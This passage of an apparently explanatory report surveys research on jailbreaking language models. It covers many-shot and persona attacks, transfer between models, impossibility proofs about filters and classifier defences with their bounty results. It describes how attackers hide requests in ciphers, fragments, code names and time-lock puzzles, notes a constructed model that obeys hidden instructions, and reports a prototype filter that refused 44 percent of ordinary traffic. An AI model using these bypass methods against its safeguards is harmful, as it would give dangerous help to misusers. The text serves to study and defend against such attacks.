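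When Anil and colleagues gave models more safety training, the line moved up but its slope stayed about the same. To see what this means for an attacker, solve the formula for the number of examples that will produce a harmful answer with some chosen probability $p^*$:

$$n^* \approx \left(\frac{C}{-\log p^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is one half and that extra training doubles $C$. The attacker then needs four times as many examples, which protects the model if that many won't fit in the prompt. But $n^*$ stays finite however much the training raises $C$, and a later model that accepts longer prompts may make the attack work again. The formula is also an extrapolation when the number of examples is far above a few hundred.

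Anil and colleagues found that learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of law, which suggests why the slope didn't move. Safety training had made the model less willing to comply at the start but hadn't changed its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Flattening the slope for all examples would also make the model worse at learning harmless tasks such as the invoices. Limiting the change to harmful examples would require the model to recognise them reliably, and a jailbreak works by defeating that recognition or the refusal that should follow it.

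### Playing a character

A model trained on novels, interviews and online arguments can write in almost anyone's voice. Later training makes the helpful assistant its default voice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from two research fellowship programmes, one of them Anthropic's, found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to this default character. The direction seems to encode both the assistant's own traits and those of the character types the assistant draws on.

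The study describes a model's position along this axis as "somewhat fragile". Deliberately written prompts can push a model away from the assistant end, which is how persona jailbreaks would work. But models also drift away from it in certain ordinary conversations, without any attack. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on any particular trick, and a model trained to refuse every known persona prompt would still have it.

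Keeping the model's internal activity within a fixed range along the axis limited the drift and steadied the model's behaviour, including under persona jailbreaks. How tight the range can be presumably depends on what people use the model for. A novelist who wants a convincing murderer needs the model to move some way from the helpful assistant, while a bank using it for customer service hardly needs it to move at all.

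### Do similar models fall to the same jailbreaks?

These mechanisms explain why one model can fail in several ways, but they don't show that a prompt that works on two models exploits the same mechanism in both. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether models that represent text similarly are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

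The study used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The average of the ten scores measured how strong the jailbreak was on that model, and the highest score determined whether it had succeeded.

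To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they took the model's internal vector about four-fifths of the way through the network and found the 100 other prompts with the nearest vectors. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

The score is 1 if the two models agree on all of the prompts' neighbours and 0 if they agree on none. The prompts were harmless so that the score would reflect how the models represent text in general rather than how they refuse.

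The researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They used AUROC, the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than guessing.

No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. AUROC also doesn't measure how many jailbreaks succeed. Two models that resist almost every jailbreak could still have a high AUROC if the few successes were on the same prompts.

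In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. A listener pointed out that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell accepted that someone could construct such cases. So similar representations of harmless text don't guarantee similar vulnerabilities, even though the two were correlated in this sample.

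A hidden third factor could explain a correlation among existing models, so Angell and colleagues also changed how similar the models were. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's caution, they mixed in its own refusals of harmful requests and none of the teacher's. Similarity rose most when a Qwen model imitated a Gemma model, from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked on the teacher more often than before. The gain was largest in the pair with the largest models.

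This is better evidence of a causal link, although imitation changes much more than one similarity score. Similarity rose quickly and levelled off early in training, while transfer kept improving. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, which is deeper than a failure of safety training to generalise. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations, because all 20 models had gone through the same general kind of safety training and the researchers never varied it independently.

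The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Base64 worked about equally well on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and a popular role-play prompt worked on only one of them. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different models. A cipher can't jailbreak a model that can't decode it, and many of the 20 open models were small. Nearly all models can follow a story, so role-play should work widely except where a company has trained against it.

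### Why words transfer better than pictures

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers an explanation for why image jailbreaks failed to transfer in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. According to the paper, every language model receives text as a sequence of discrete tokens, while images pass through a component learned separately for each model. Changing an image's pixels is then much like interfering with one model's internal vectors.

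Suppose one network turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $Ax$ and then into an output $BAx$. A second network uses $RA$ for the first step and $BR^{-1}$ for the second, where $R$ is any transformation that can be undone. Because $R^{-1}$ cancels $R$, both networks give the same output for every input, so any input that fools one will fool the other. But if an attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to each network's internal vector, the first output changes by $B\delta$ and the second by $BR^{-1}\delta$, which could be entirely different.

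An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), proves the distinction in a simple setting of this kind. It also reports that attacks on a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others. Such attacks could transfer between two models when their internal geometries were similar enough.

On this account, a jailbreak in plain language transfers partly because all the models read the same language and give its words similar meanings. No vendor would want to remove that similarity. The account also helps explain why computed suffixes transfer only some of the time, since they are text but are tuned to particular models.

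### Shared data and copied answers

Models may also resemble each other because of how they were trained. Angell suggested in the talk that models in one family are more alike because companies often train them on the same data or train one to imitate another. Jailbreaks can also transfer from a base model to a new model fine-tuned from it, and *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the base model's internal representations could be used to predict which ones would, with about 75 percent accuracy.

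In the imitation experiment, training a Qwen model on Llama's harmless answers was enough to make jailbreaks transfer better between the two, even though the models come from different companies. A company that trains on a competitor's output, deliberately or because so much of it is on the web, could therefore introduce some of the competitor's weaknesses into its own model, even if that output includes no harmful answers. The model could also acquire some of the competitor's defences. In Angell's example, a Qwen model that had complied with a role-play jailbreak began to refuse it after training on Llama's answers, although these included no refusals.

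No one knows how much of today's transfer comes from copying. Jailbreaks already transferred between the three pairs before the imitation training, which then increased the transfer. That suggests direct imitation isn't necessary for transfer, but the original models may already have had common sources. None of these experiments compared models trained on entirely separate text and refusal examples, which would be the cleanest test but very expensive.

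Even that test might show a lot of transfer. Angell and colleagues took their similarity score from work on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on the same representation of the world because they are all modelling the same world. If the hypothesis is right, companies would gain little by collecting their data independently. If it is wrong, models are similar partly because companies train them on the same internet text, and more varied training would make jailbreaks transfer less, though it would not make any single model safe.

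### Which causes could developers remove?

"Design-inherent" fits some of these causes much better than others. Learning from a prompt and playing characters are roughly comparable to speculative execution in a processor, because users would lose something valuable without them. The same is true of reading ciphers and rare languages, and of understanding requests written in verse.

Shallow refusal is different because no user benefits from it. No one benefits either when a model detects that a request is harmful and answers anyway. Both look like defects of current training, and the partial success of attempts to fix them supports that interpretation.

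Mismatched generalisation is harder to classify as a bug or a design flaw. The gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers is unintended, and developers can close any part of it they know about, but each new ability widens it. In 2023 Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in one simple cipher and that its successor might. They argued that safety mechanisms would have to become as sophisticated as the model they protect, which means developers have to repeat the work of closing the gap for every new model.

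Competing objectives would also persist to some extent under better training. A model that should usually help and sometimes refuse needs a boundary between the two. Russinovich and colleagues, in ACM Queue, call it a "ragged boundary" because what counts as harm depends on the context. They think jailbreaks are probably inherent in language models in general, not only in the present generation. The evidence for that wider claim is thin. All the experiments used models that share the transformer architecture and a general training method, so they can't show whether the architecture is the cause.

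The comparison with Spectre also shows why a useful feature that attackers exploit needn't make the whole system insecure. Speculative execution became dangerous because processors left traces of abandoned work in the cache. Similarly, a model's ability to learn from a prompt defeats a safeguard only when the safeguard is itself a learned behaviour that the prompt can change. Angell and colleagues therefore favour separate safeguard classifiers, which developers can update without retraining the model, though users may find ways to evade a classifier too.

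If this division is right, repairs to safety training should stop some families of jailbreak sooner than others. Angell's impression in early 2026 was that computed suffixes fail against most current models, and that persona attacks have become the most common and successful kind.

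## Has it been proved that jailbreaks cannot be eliminated?

Russinovich and colleagues called jailbreaks inherent to language models, and Anthropic wrote that full robustness is probably impossible. Both statements were expert judgements. Since 2023 other researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks cannot be eliminated, and several have succeeded for particular kinds of defence. Nobody has proved it for every defence of every model, and the proofs so far rest on assumptions that a developer can sometimes break.

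### A bad component and a long enough prompt

A model learns from polite text and from abusive text, and can write both. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent this as a mixture. Before it reads any prompt, the model gives a text $s$ the probability

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s),$$

where $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad one. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small.

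Any probability distribution can be split in two like this, so the formula alone assumes very little. The proof depends on two conditions. First, the components must be distinguishable by the text they produce. For sentences drawn from the bad component, the logarithm of the ratio of a sentence's probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$ must average at least $\beta$. Second, the bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt. If every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), the component's average score must never rise above some negative number $\gamma$.

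The attacker then writes a prompt that the bad component would be likely to produce and the good one would not. By Bayes' rule, each sentence shifts the odds between the two components:

$$\text{odds of the bad component after } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose each sentence the attacker writes supplies 0.5 nats of evidence, and so multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the odds start at 1 to 999 and become even when $e^{0.5n} = 999$, which takes about 14 sentences. If more safety training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, reducing $\alpha$ to 0.000001, the attacker needs about 28 sentences, or twice as many.

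Even odds are only a halfway point. The theorem states that for any small $\varepsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and that a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences is enough. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, that is about 21 sentences in the first example and 35 in the second. Suppressing the bad component therefore raises the attacker's cost only logarithmically.

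Other defences also lengthen the text an attacker needs. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds an amount proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer generates $n$ answers and releases the best one, the attacker needs $(\ln n)/\beta$ more sentences, which is about nine in the example when $n = 100$.

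A cap on prompt length can help. With a limit of ten sentences at 0.5 nats each, the bad component reaches a probability of about 13 percent in the first example and 0.015 percent in the second. But Wolf and colleagues' formula gives a sufficient length, not a minimum, so a shorter prompt with more evidence in each sentence may also work. If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a successful prompt exists. Ordinary training is unlikely to achieve that, since language models normally give every string at least a tiny probability. However, a tiny probability of producing a dangerous recipe doesn't imply that the model has a component that reliably writes such recipes.

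Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Meta's Llama 2 models. They could not extract a model's true bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used sentences it generated as the prompt. For one behaviour, agreeableness, they estimated that the 13-billion-parameter chat model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, close to the observed result. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

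These experiments show that the mechanism can operate in a real model. But they concerned attitudes, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and measured the next sentence. Producing a long, correct set of dangerous instructions is a different task. Anil and colleagues' many-shot results show that more text helps the attacker, as the theorem predicts. However, with a constant $\beta$, $-\log p$ should at first fall linearly with prompt length, and they measured a power law, so real models are evidently more complicated than a fixed mixture of two components.

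The paper by Wolf and colleagues proves that safety training can't make a model fully robust to prompts of unlimited length if it leaves behind a component of this kind. Whether a given model has such a component is an empirical question. The result is therefore narrower than a commenter on the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* suggested in calling the paper "solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking cannot be fixed".

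### Judging an answer by its meaning

If training leaves harmful answers possible, a company can try to block them before they reach the user. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that assess a text by its meaning, as safeguard classifiers do.

Glukhov and colleagues' first argument concerns programs, which many models can write. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as doing no harm. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it is unsure about, though such a filter would block some harmless ones. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical obstacle, and people still find it useful.

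The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies. They also stipulate that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. A filter that sees only the output, and doesn't know which codes the user has, must therefore treat every text as possibly forbidden, so it can only permit everything or block everything.

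This is a strict result about a very demanding standard. Current models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, though they make fewer with a tool that runs programs. A filter can also check the user's request, which may spell out the code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their impossibility result for outputs doesn't cover a filter that reads both the request and the output, but such a filter would have to work out what the user's instructions do, which raises the same difficulty as working out what a program does.

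The third argument is that a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful, without using a code. This is called a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have legitimate uses. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot check the assembled result. In the most extreme version, even a filter that permits only two different answers could let through any text, because a sufficiently obedient model could use the two answers as the zeros and ones of a message.

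The user has to know how to combine the parts, which can be the main difficulty. A model that lists the alphabet has supplied every letter of every recipe, but only someone who already has the recipe can put them in order. How much a mosaic attack reveals therefore depends on the task, and Glukhov and colleagues say it must be assessed case by case. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and supplement their filters with access controls and user monitoring.

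*TwinGate* (2026) tests a form of monitoring that looks for fragments of the same harmful task across many requests, even when the operator can't trace those requests to a user. The paper derives a limit on how many fragments can stay below the detection threshold, and argues that the effort of finding suitable wording grows exponentially with the number of fragments. Some attacks by opponents who knew how the system worked still succeeded, but developers don't have to use the memoryless filter that the mosaic argument assumes.

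### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that checks every prompt has to be quick and cheap to run, so companies make it smaller than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that the resulting difference in computing power can make prompt filtering impossible.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to keep messages unreadable until a later time. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that can't be sped up by using more computers in parallel. A filter that does less computation than that can't determine what the puzzle contains.

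Let $G$ be any source of innocent prompts, provided that they are varied enough. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is another source $G'$ and a language model $M'$ such that prompts from $G'$ make $M'$ produce harmful output, while every filter $F$ that runs much faster than $M'$ satisfies

$$\Pr[F \text{ accepts a prompt from } G'] \approx \Pr[F \text{ accepts a prompt from } G].$$

The proof relies on hiding a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot statistically distinguish the resulting prompt from ordinary text, so if it accepts nearly all innocent prompts, as a useful filter must, it will also accept nearly all of these harmful ones.

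Cryptographers widely believe that time-lock puzzles exist, though this is unproven, and the gap in computing power is realistic. The unusual element is the model $M'$. The theorem states that a vulnerable model exists, and the proof constructs one that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds, rather than starting from a model that some company has built. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that flaws dismissed as theoretical have later become real. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves exploited such a flaw to take more than $60 million.

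Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing time, but they assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has published a key for attackers to use. These assumptions fit a sabotaged model better than a jailbroken one, because the model is already set up to help the attacker. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. They show that an attack can survive the rewriting if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text, could survive the same edits.

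For filters that read the answer, Ball and colleagues prove that for every model $M$ there is a model $M'$ and a standard of harm such that $M'$ produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from those of $M$. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the proof constructs the standard of harm and hides the harm in a puzzle that takes exponentially long to open, so someone who wants usable instructions couldn't open it either. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with less obvious harm, such as a business plan with a discriminatory effect that is hard to foresee.

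The main result, as summarized in lecture notes from MIT (2026), is that input filtering alone can't ensure alignment if the filter uses substantially less computation than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes further, reporting that jailbreaks will always exist if companies devote fewer computing resources to safety than to capability. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it guarantees only that some models, not all, can't be protected by such a filter. The conference version of the paper has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

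Quanta Magazine also describes an experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley and his collaborators disguised forbidden requests with a simple cipher that the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't decode but the models could. They used no real cryptography. This is good evidence that differences in ability between filter and model matter in deployed products. A slightly better filter could decode that cipher, but the theorem gives a reason to expect that the model could still decode some harder disguise that the filter couldn't.

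A vendor defending its own model also has options that the theorem leaves out. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter's designer doesn't trust the model and can't use its internals when a prompt arrives. The vendor can inspect those internals, and may notice that the model has decoded something harmful. It could also run a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to align the filter, and might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker when one company makes both and wants the filter as a second check, but that check might double the cost of every answer.

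### The proofs of 2025 and 2026

Later papers have mostly extended these arguments. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem about output filters in a general cryptographic framework. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on AI security from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper also sets out guardrails for inputs, models and applications, which implies that imperfect protection still has value.

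Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) analyse safety training combined with filtering in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They assume that safety training never reduces the probability of any answer to zero, and that a filter can query the model at most $q$ times for each prompt. Under these assumptions, they claim, the rate of harmful answers has a floor above zero, whichever filter the developer uses. This can't be true of every filter, because one that replaces every answer with a refusal makes no queries and lets nothing harmful through. The claim can hold only if the filter has to choose one of the model's own answers and can't reliably recognise the harmful ones.

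Their experiments are also weak support for a floor. With a 120-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron model, the harmful rate was 24 percent when the filter was given one answer, 12 percent with 16 answers and 9 percent with 64. The improvement slowed, but the rate was still falling at the last measurement, so it is unclear where it would stop. The filters looked mainly for keywords, and Dutt and colleagues also used a keyword rule to determine which answers counted as harmful. They caution that their results are not definitive lower bounds and don't show that alignment is impossible.

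Another proof concerns defences that rewrite prompts. Suppose that prompts form a connected space, that the defence is continuous, meaning it sends nearby prompts to nearby results, and that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged. It must then also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, because a continuous rule that changes nothing inside a region can't start making changes at its edge. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, a web page that accompanies the proof, explains that all three conditions are necessary. The theorem doesn't apply to a blocklist or a classifier that answers yes or no, because neither is continuous. As with the CERT Coordination Center's 2020 note, the mathematics fits text less well than it fits images and sound.

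### Existence and cost

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show an attacker how to find it. A short string opens every password-protected account, but if the password is 12 random letters and digits, it is one of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ possibilities, which is enough to stop most people from guessing it. Cryptographers rely on the same distinction, since anyone with unlimited time could break most ciphers by trying every key.

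Jailbreaks are usually easier to find than passwords because a partly successful prompt can show an attacker what to change, whereas a wrong password gives no hint of the right one. Published attacks also provide a starting point. The theorems don't establish how fast this search goes or how much a better defence slows it. Wolf and colleagues come closest to doing so, because their proof includes a way to construct the prompt. Their method requires samples from the model's bad component, which an outsider doesn't have, although a fine-tuned copy worked well enough as a substitute in their work on Llama 2. By contrast, McIlroy and colleagues backed their general argument about Spectre with working attacks on real processors.

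Researchers have begun to measure the attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation used at each step of an attack. If an attacker uses a second language model to rewrite a failed prompt, for example, the paper adds $2N_AL_A$ operations to that step, where $N_A$ is the number of parameters in the second model and $L_A$ is the length of the text it handles. Two models may therefore have very different scores even if attackers can eventually jailbreak both.

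Limits on prediction may even help the defender, because an attacker may not be able to break a model in a predictable way. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky prove that when people can influence a model only through examples in the prompt, the number of mistakes it will make on restricted requests can be impossible even to approximate. This also means that a developer can't be sure how safe the model is.

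The theorems about prompts and filters also leave out what happens to an attacker who fails. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability $d$. The chance of success before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}.$$

If $p$ is 1 percent and nobody is ever banned, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If the company detects one failed attempt in five and bans the account, the chance of success falls to about 5 percent per account, even though the model and its filter are no harder to fool. The attacker would then need about 21 accounts on average, and the company can charge for each one or require proof of identity. These measures don't work against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer or who has practised on a similar model first.

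Removing dangerous knowledge from a model breaks a different assumption, because a prompt that stops the model from refusing may still not get a working answer. Dutt and colleagues recommend changing what a model can represent rather than only adding stronger filters.

### Good enough for a given purpose

An impossibility theorem of this kind rules out a failure rate of exactly zero. A company usually needs a rate below some threshold, and a theorem that gives no useful lower bound on the rate is compatible with almost any threshold. For example, Su, Kempe and Ullrich prove in *Mission Impossible* that jailbreaks are unavoidable under current safety training based on human feedback. They then use the same theory to design a change to the training, and report better safety against every attack they tested.

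The threshold depends on how much harm one failure does and how often people try. A shop's chatbot that can be made to swear once in 10,000 attempts is probably good enough, because the customer who provoked it is usually the only one who sees the result. The same rate might be too high for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people. At that rate, 1,000 people making ten independent attempts each would succeed once on average.

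However, attempts often aren't independent. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, and everyone else can then succeed on the first try until the company responds. In that case, the average failure rate matters less than how long the jailbreak takes to find and how quickly the company can block it.

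## How far can jailbreaks be fixed in practice, and at what cost?

Companies routinely block particular jailbreak techniques once they learn of them, and safeguard classifiers have made some whole families of attacks much harder to carry out. Attempts to remove the weakness behind such a family have made less progress. For example, the change that Ben-Tov and colleagues made to models' attention targets only computed suffixes.

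### Old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests each new model against its whole catalogue. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June 2026. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release, which cut the testing short. 0DIN also sells a scanning tool, so it has a commercial interest in showing that new models need testing.

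The drop is good evidence that jailbreaks go out of date, but weaker evidence that new ones have become harder to find, since a developer can prepare for known attacks. Testers who adapt their attacks to each defence have broken many that looked strong when published. Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how much harm the 11 surviving jailbreaks could do.

### A filter that refused almost half of everything

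Anthropic's main attempt to make a whole family of attacks harder began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks on one subject: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An amateur trying to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. One lucky answer would therefore help him far less than a method that works on nearly every question.

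The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow and what to block. In chemistry, for example, it allowed explanations of household chemicals and blocked advice on acquiring restricted ones. The researchers had a language model without safety training use the list to write example requests and answers of both kinds, then had these translated, paraphrased and disguised with known jailbreak methods. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high.

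To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they received answered all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful tester's reports together answered six.

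Many of the highest-scoring attempts exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second version with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and it added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. They tested it with automated jailbreaks that asked about chemical weapons, some of which disguised the questions in ways absent from its training. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent.

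The paper's abstract reports the two sets of results together, but they come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours trying to break a version that refused almost half of all requests. The version that was practical to deploy was tested on a prepared set of attacks that couldn't adapt to its responses.

Neither version changed the model behind the classifiers very much. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, almost all of the protection came from the classifiers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16 percent of the time, and the ordinary safety-trained model did so about 14 percent of the time. With both classifiers, the rate was 0.5 percent. The first two rates are low because testers had softened many of their questions.

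### People attack the affordable version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They put a pair of low-overhead classifiers around a later Claude model and again paid people to attack it. In 695,000 attempts, the testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported working an average of 27 hours.

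The attackers had found two gaps. Some split a forbidden request into fragments, scattered them through harmless material such as a computer program, and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code, using innocent names for sensitive chemicals, so a classifier that saw the answer without the question couldn't recognize it as harmful. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted in theory that any filter that reads only the output would have this second problem.

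These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The difference suggests that an attacker who kept looking might find a disguise that reduced the model's accuracy less.

Anthropic closed much of the gap by using one classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This classifier took 50 percent more computation than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to avoid running it on every conversation. In their final version, a linear probe, which is a small calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces that activity anyway. When the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5 percent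 of traffic, a separate classifier also examines the conversation and the system combines the two scores. Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters doesn't cover filters that use the model's internal activity.

| Safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
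| One classifier that reads question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version would have refused one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those requests presumably deserved refusal, so it would have wrongly refused fewer than one in 2,000. The new system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running the model, if the older pair added about 24 percent, as the classifiers in the 2025 study did.

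Testers spent roughly 1,736 hours on this version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. It did not get the system to answer all eight questions. But one discovery is too few to show how much safer the system is. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four discoveries on average. If discoveries are independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness.

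The results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system that ran a small classifier and then a larger one. Outside experts found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has measured how long it takes to jailbreak several companies' models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

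The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the 40-fold figure to the models with the strongest safeguards and to certain categories of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the speaker's team needed about ten minutes for requests outside the categories that companies have concentrated on. The time also varied by company, with some providers' latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

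In 2026 AISI's testers could still develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

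The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better in this respect. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's own system card, reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbroken model could carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. It also appeared to score as well as usual on public tests of hacking ability, whereas the attacks on Claude Opus 4 had reduced that model's capability. Forkast adds that Irregular, a security laboratory, confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, so a jailbreak would give attackers a useful capability.

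OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that the company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class processors, or about 80 years on a single one. OpenAI promises further searches after release. Yet outsiders found another jailbreak in every round of testing.

A criminal group may have little trouble getting six hours of an expert's time, and it only needs them once. Raising the time a jailbreak takes from minutes to hours still keeps out casual users and gives the vendor longer to catch someone who is experimenting.

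### The suspension of Fable 5

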